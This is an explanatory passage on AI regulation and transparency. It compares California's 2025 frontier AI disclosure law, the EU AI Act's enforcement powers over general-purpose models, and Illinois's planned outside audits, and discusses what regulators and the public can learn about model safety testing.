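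In September 2025, California passed a law on advanced AI that took effect the following January. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new advanced model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the individual reports stay confidential. The law does not require an independent audit, so the state has adopted more of the report's advice on disclosure than on verification.

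The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate models that may pose risks across the EU. A developer that refuses access faces a fine, so the Commission, unlike the UK AI Security Institute, does not depend on developers' goodwill.

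The public gets much less information than the Commission. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but most technical documentation goes only to regulators or to companies that build on the model. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act doesn't require them to publish evaluation results. Experts writing a report may therefore know that a regulator has tested a model but be unable to cite the results.

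Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. When the California report came out in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were still considering bills that combined such audits with published safety protocols. Regular audits could show whether developers keep their promises, but how much they help expert reports will depend on what the public version contains. A statement that a developer passed would add little unless it also named the auditor, described the tests and access, with dates, and listed any remaining problems.
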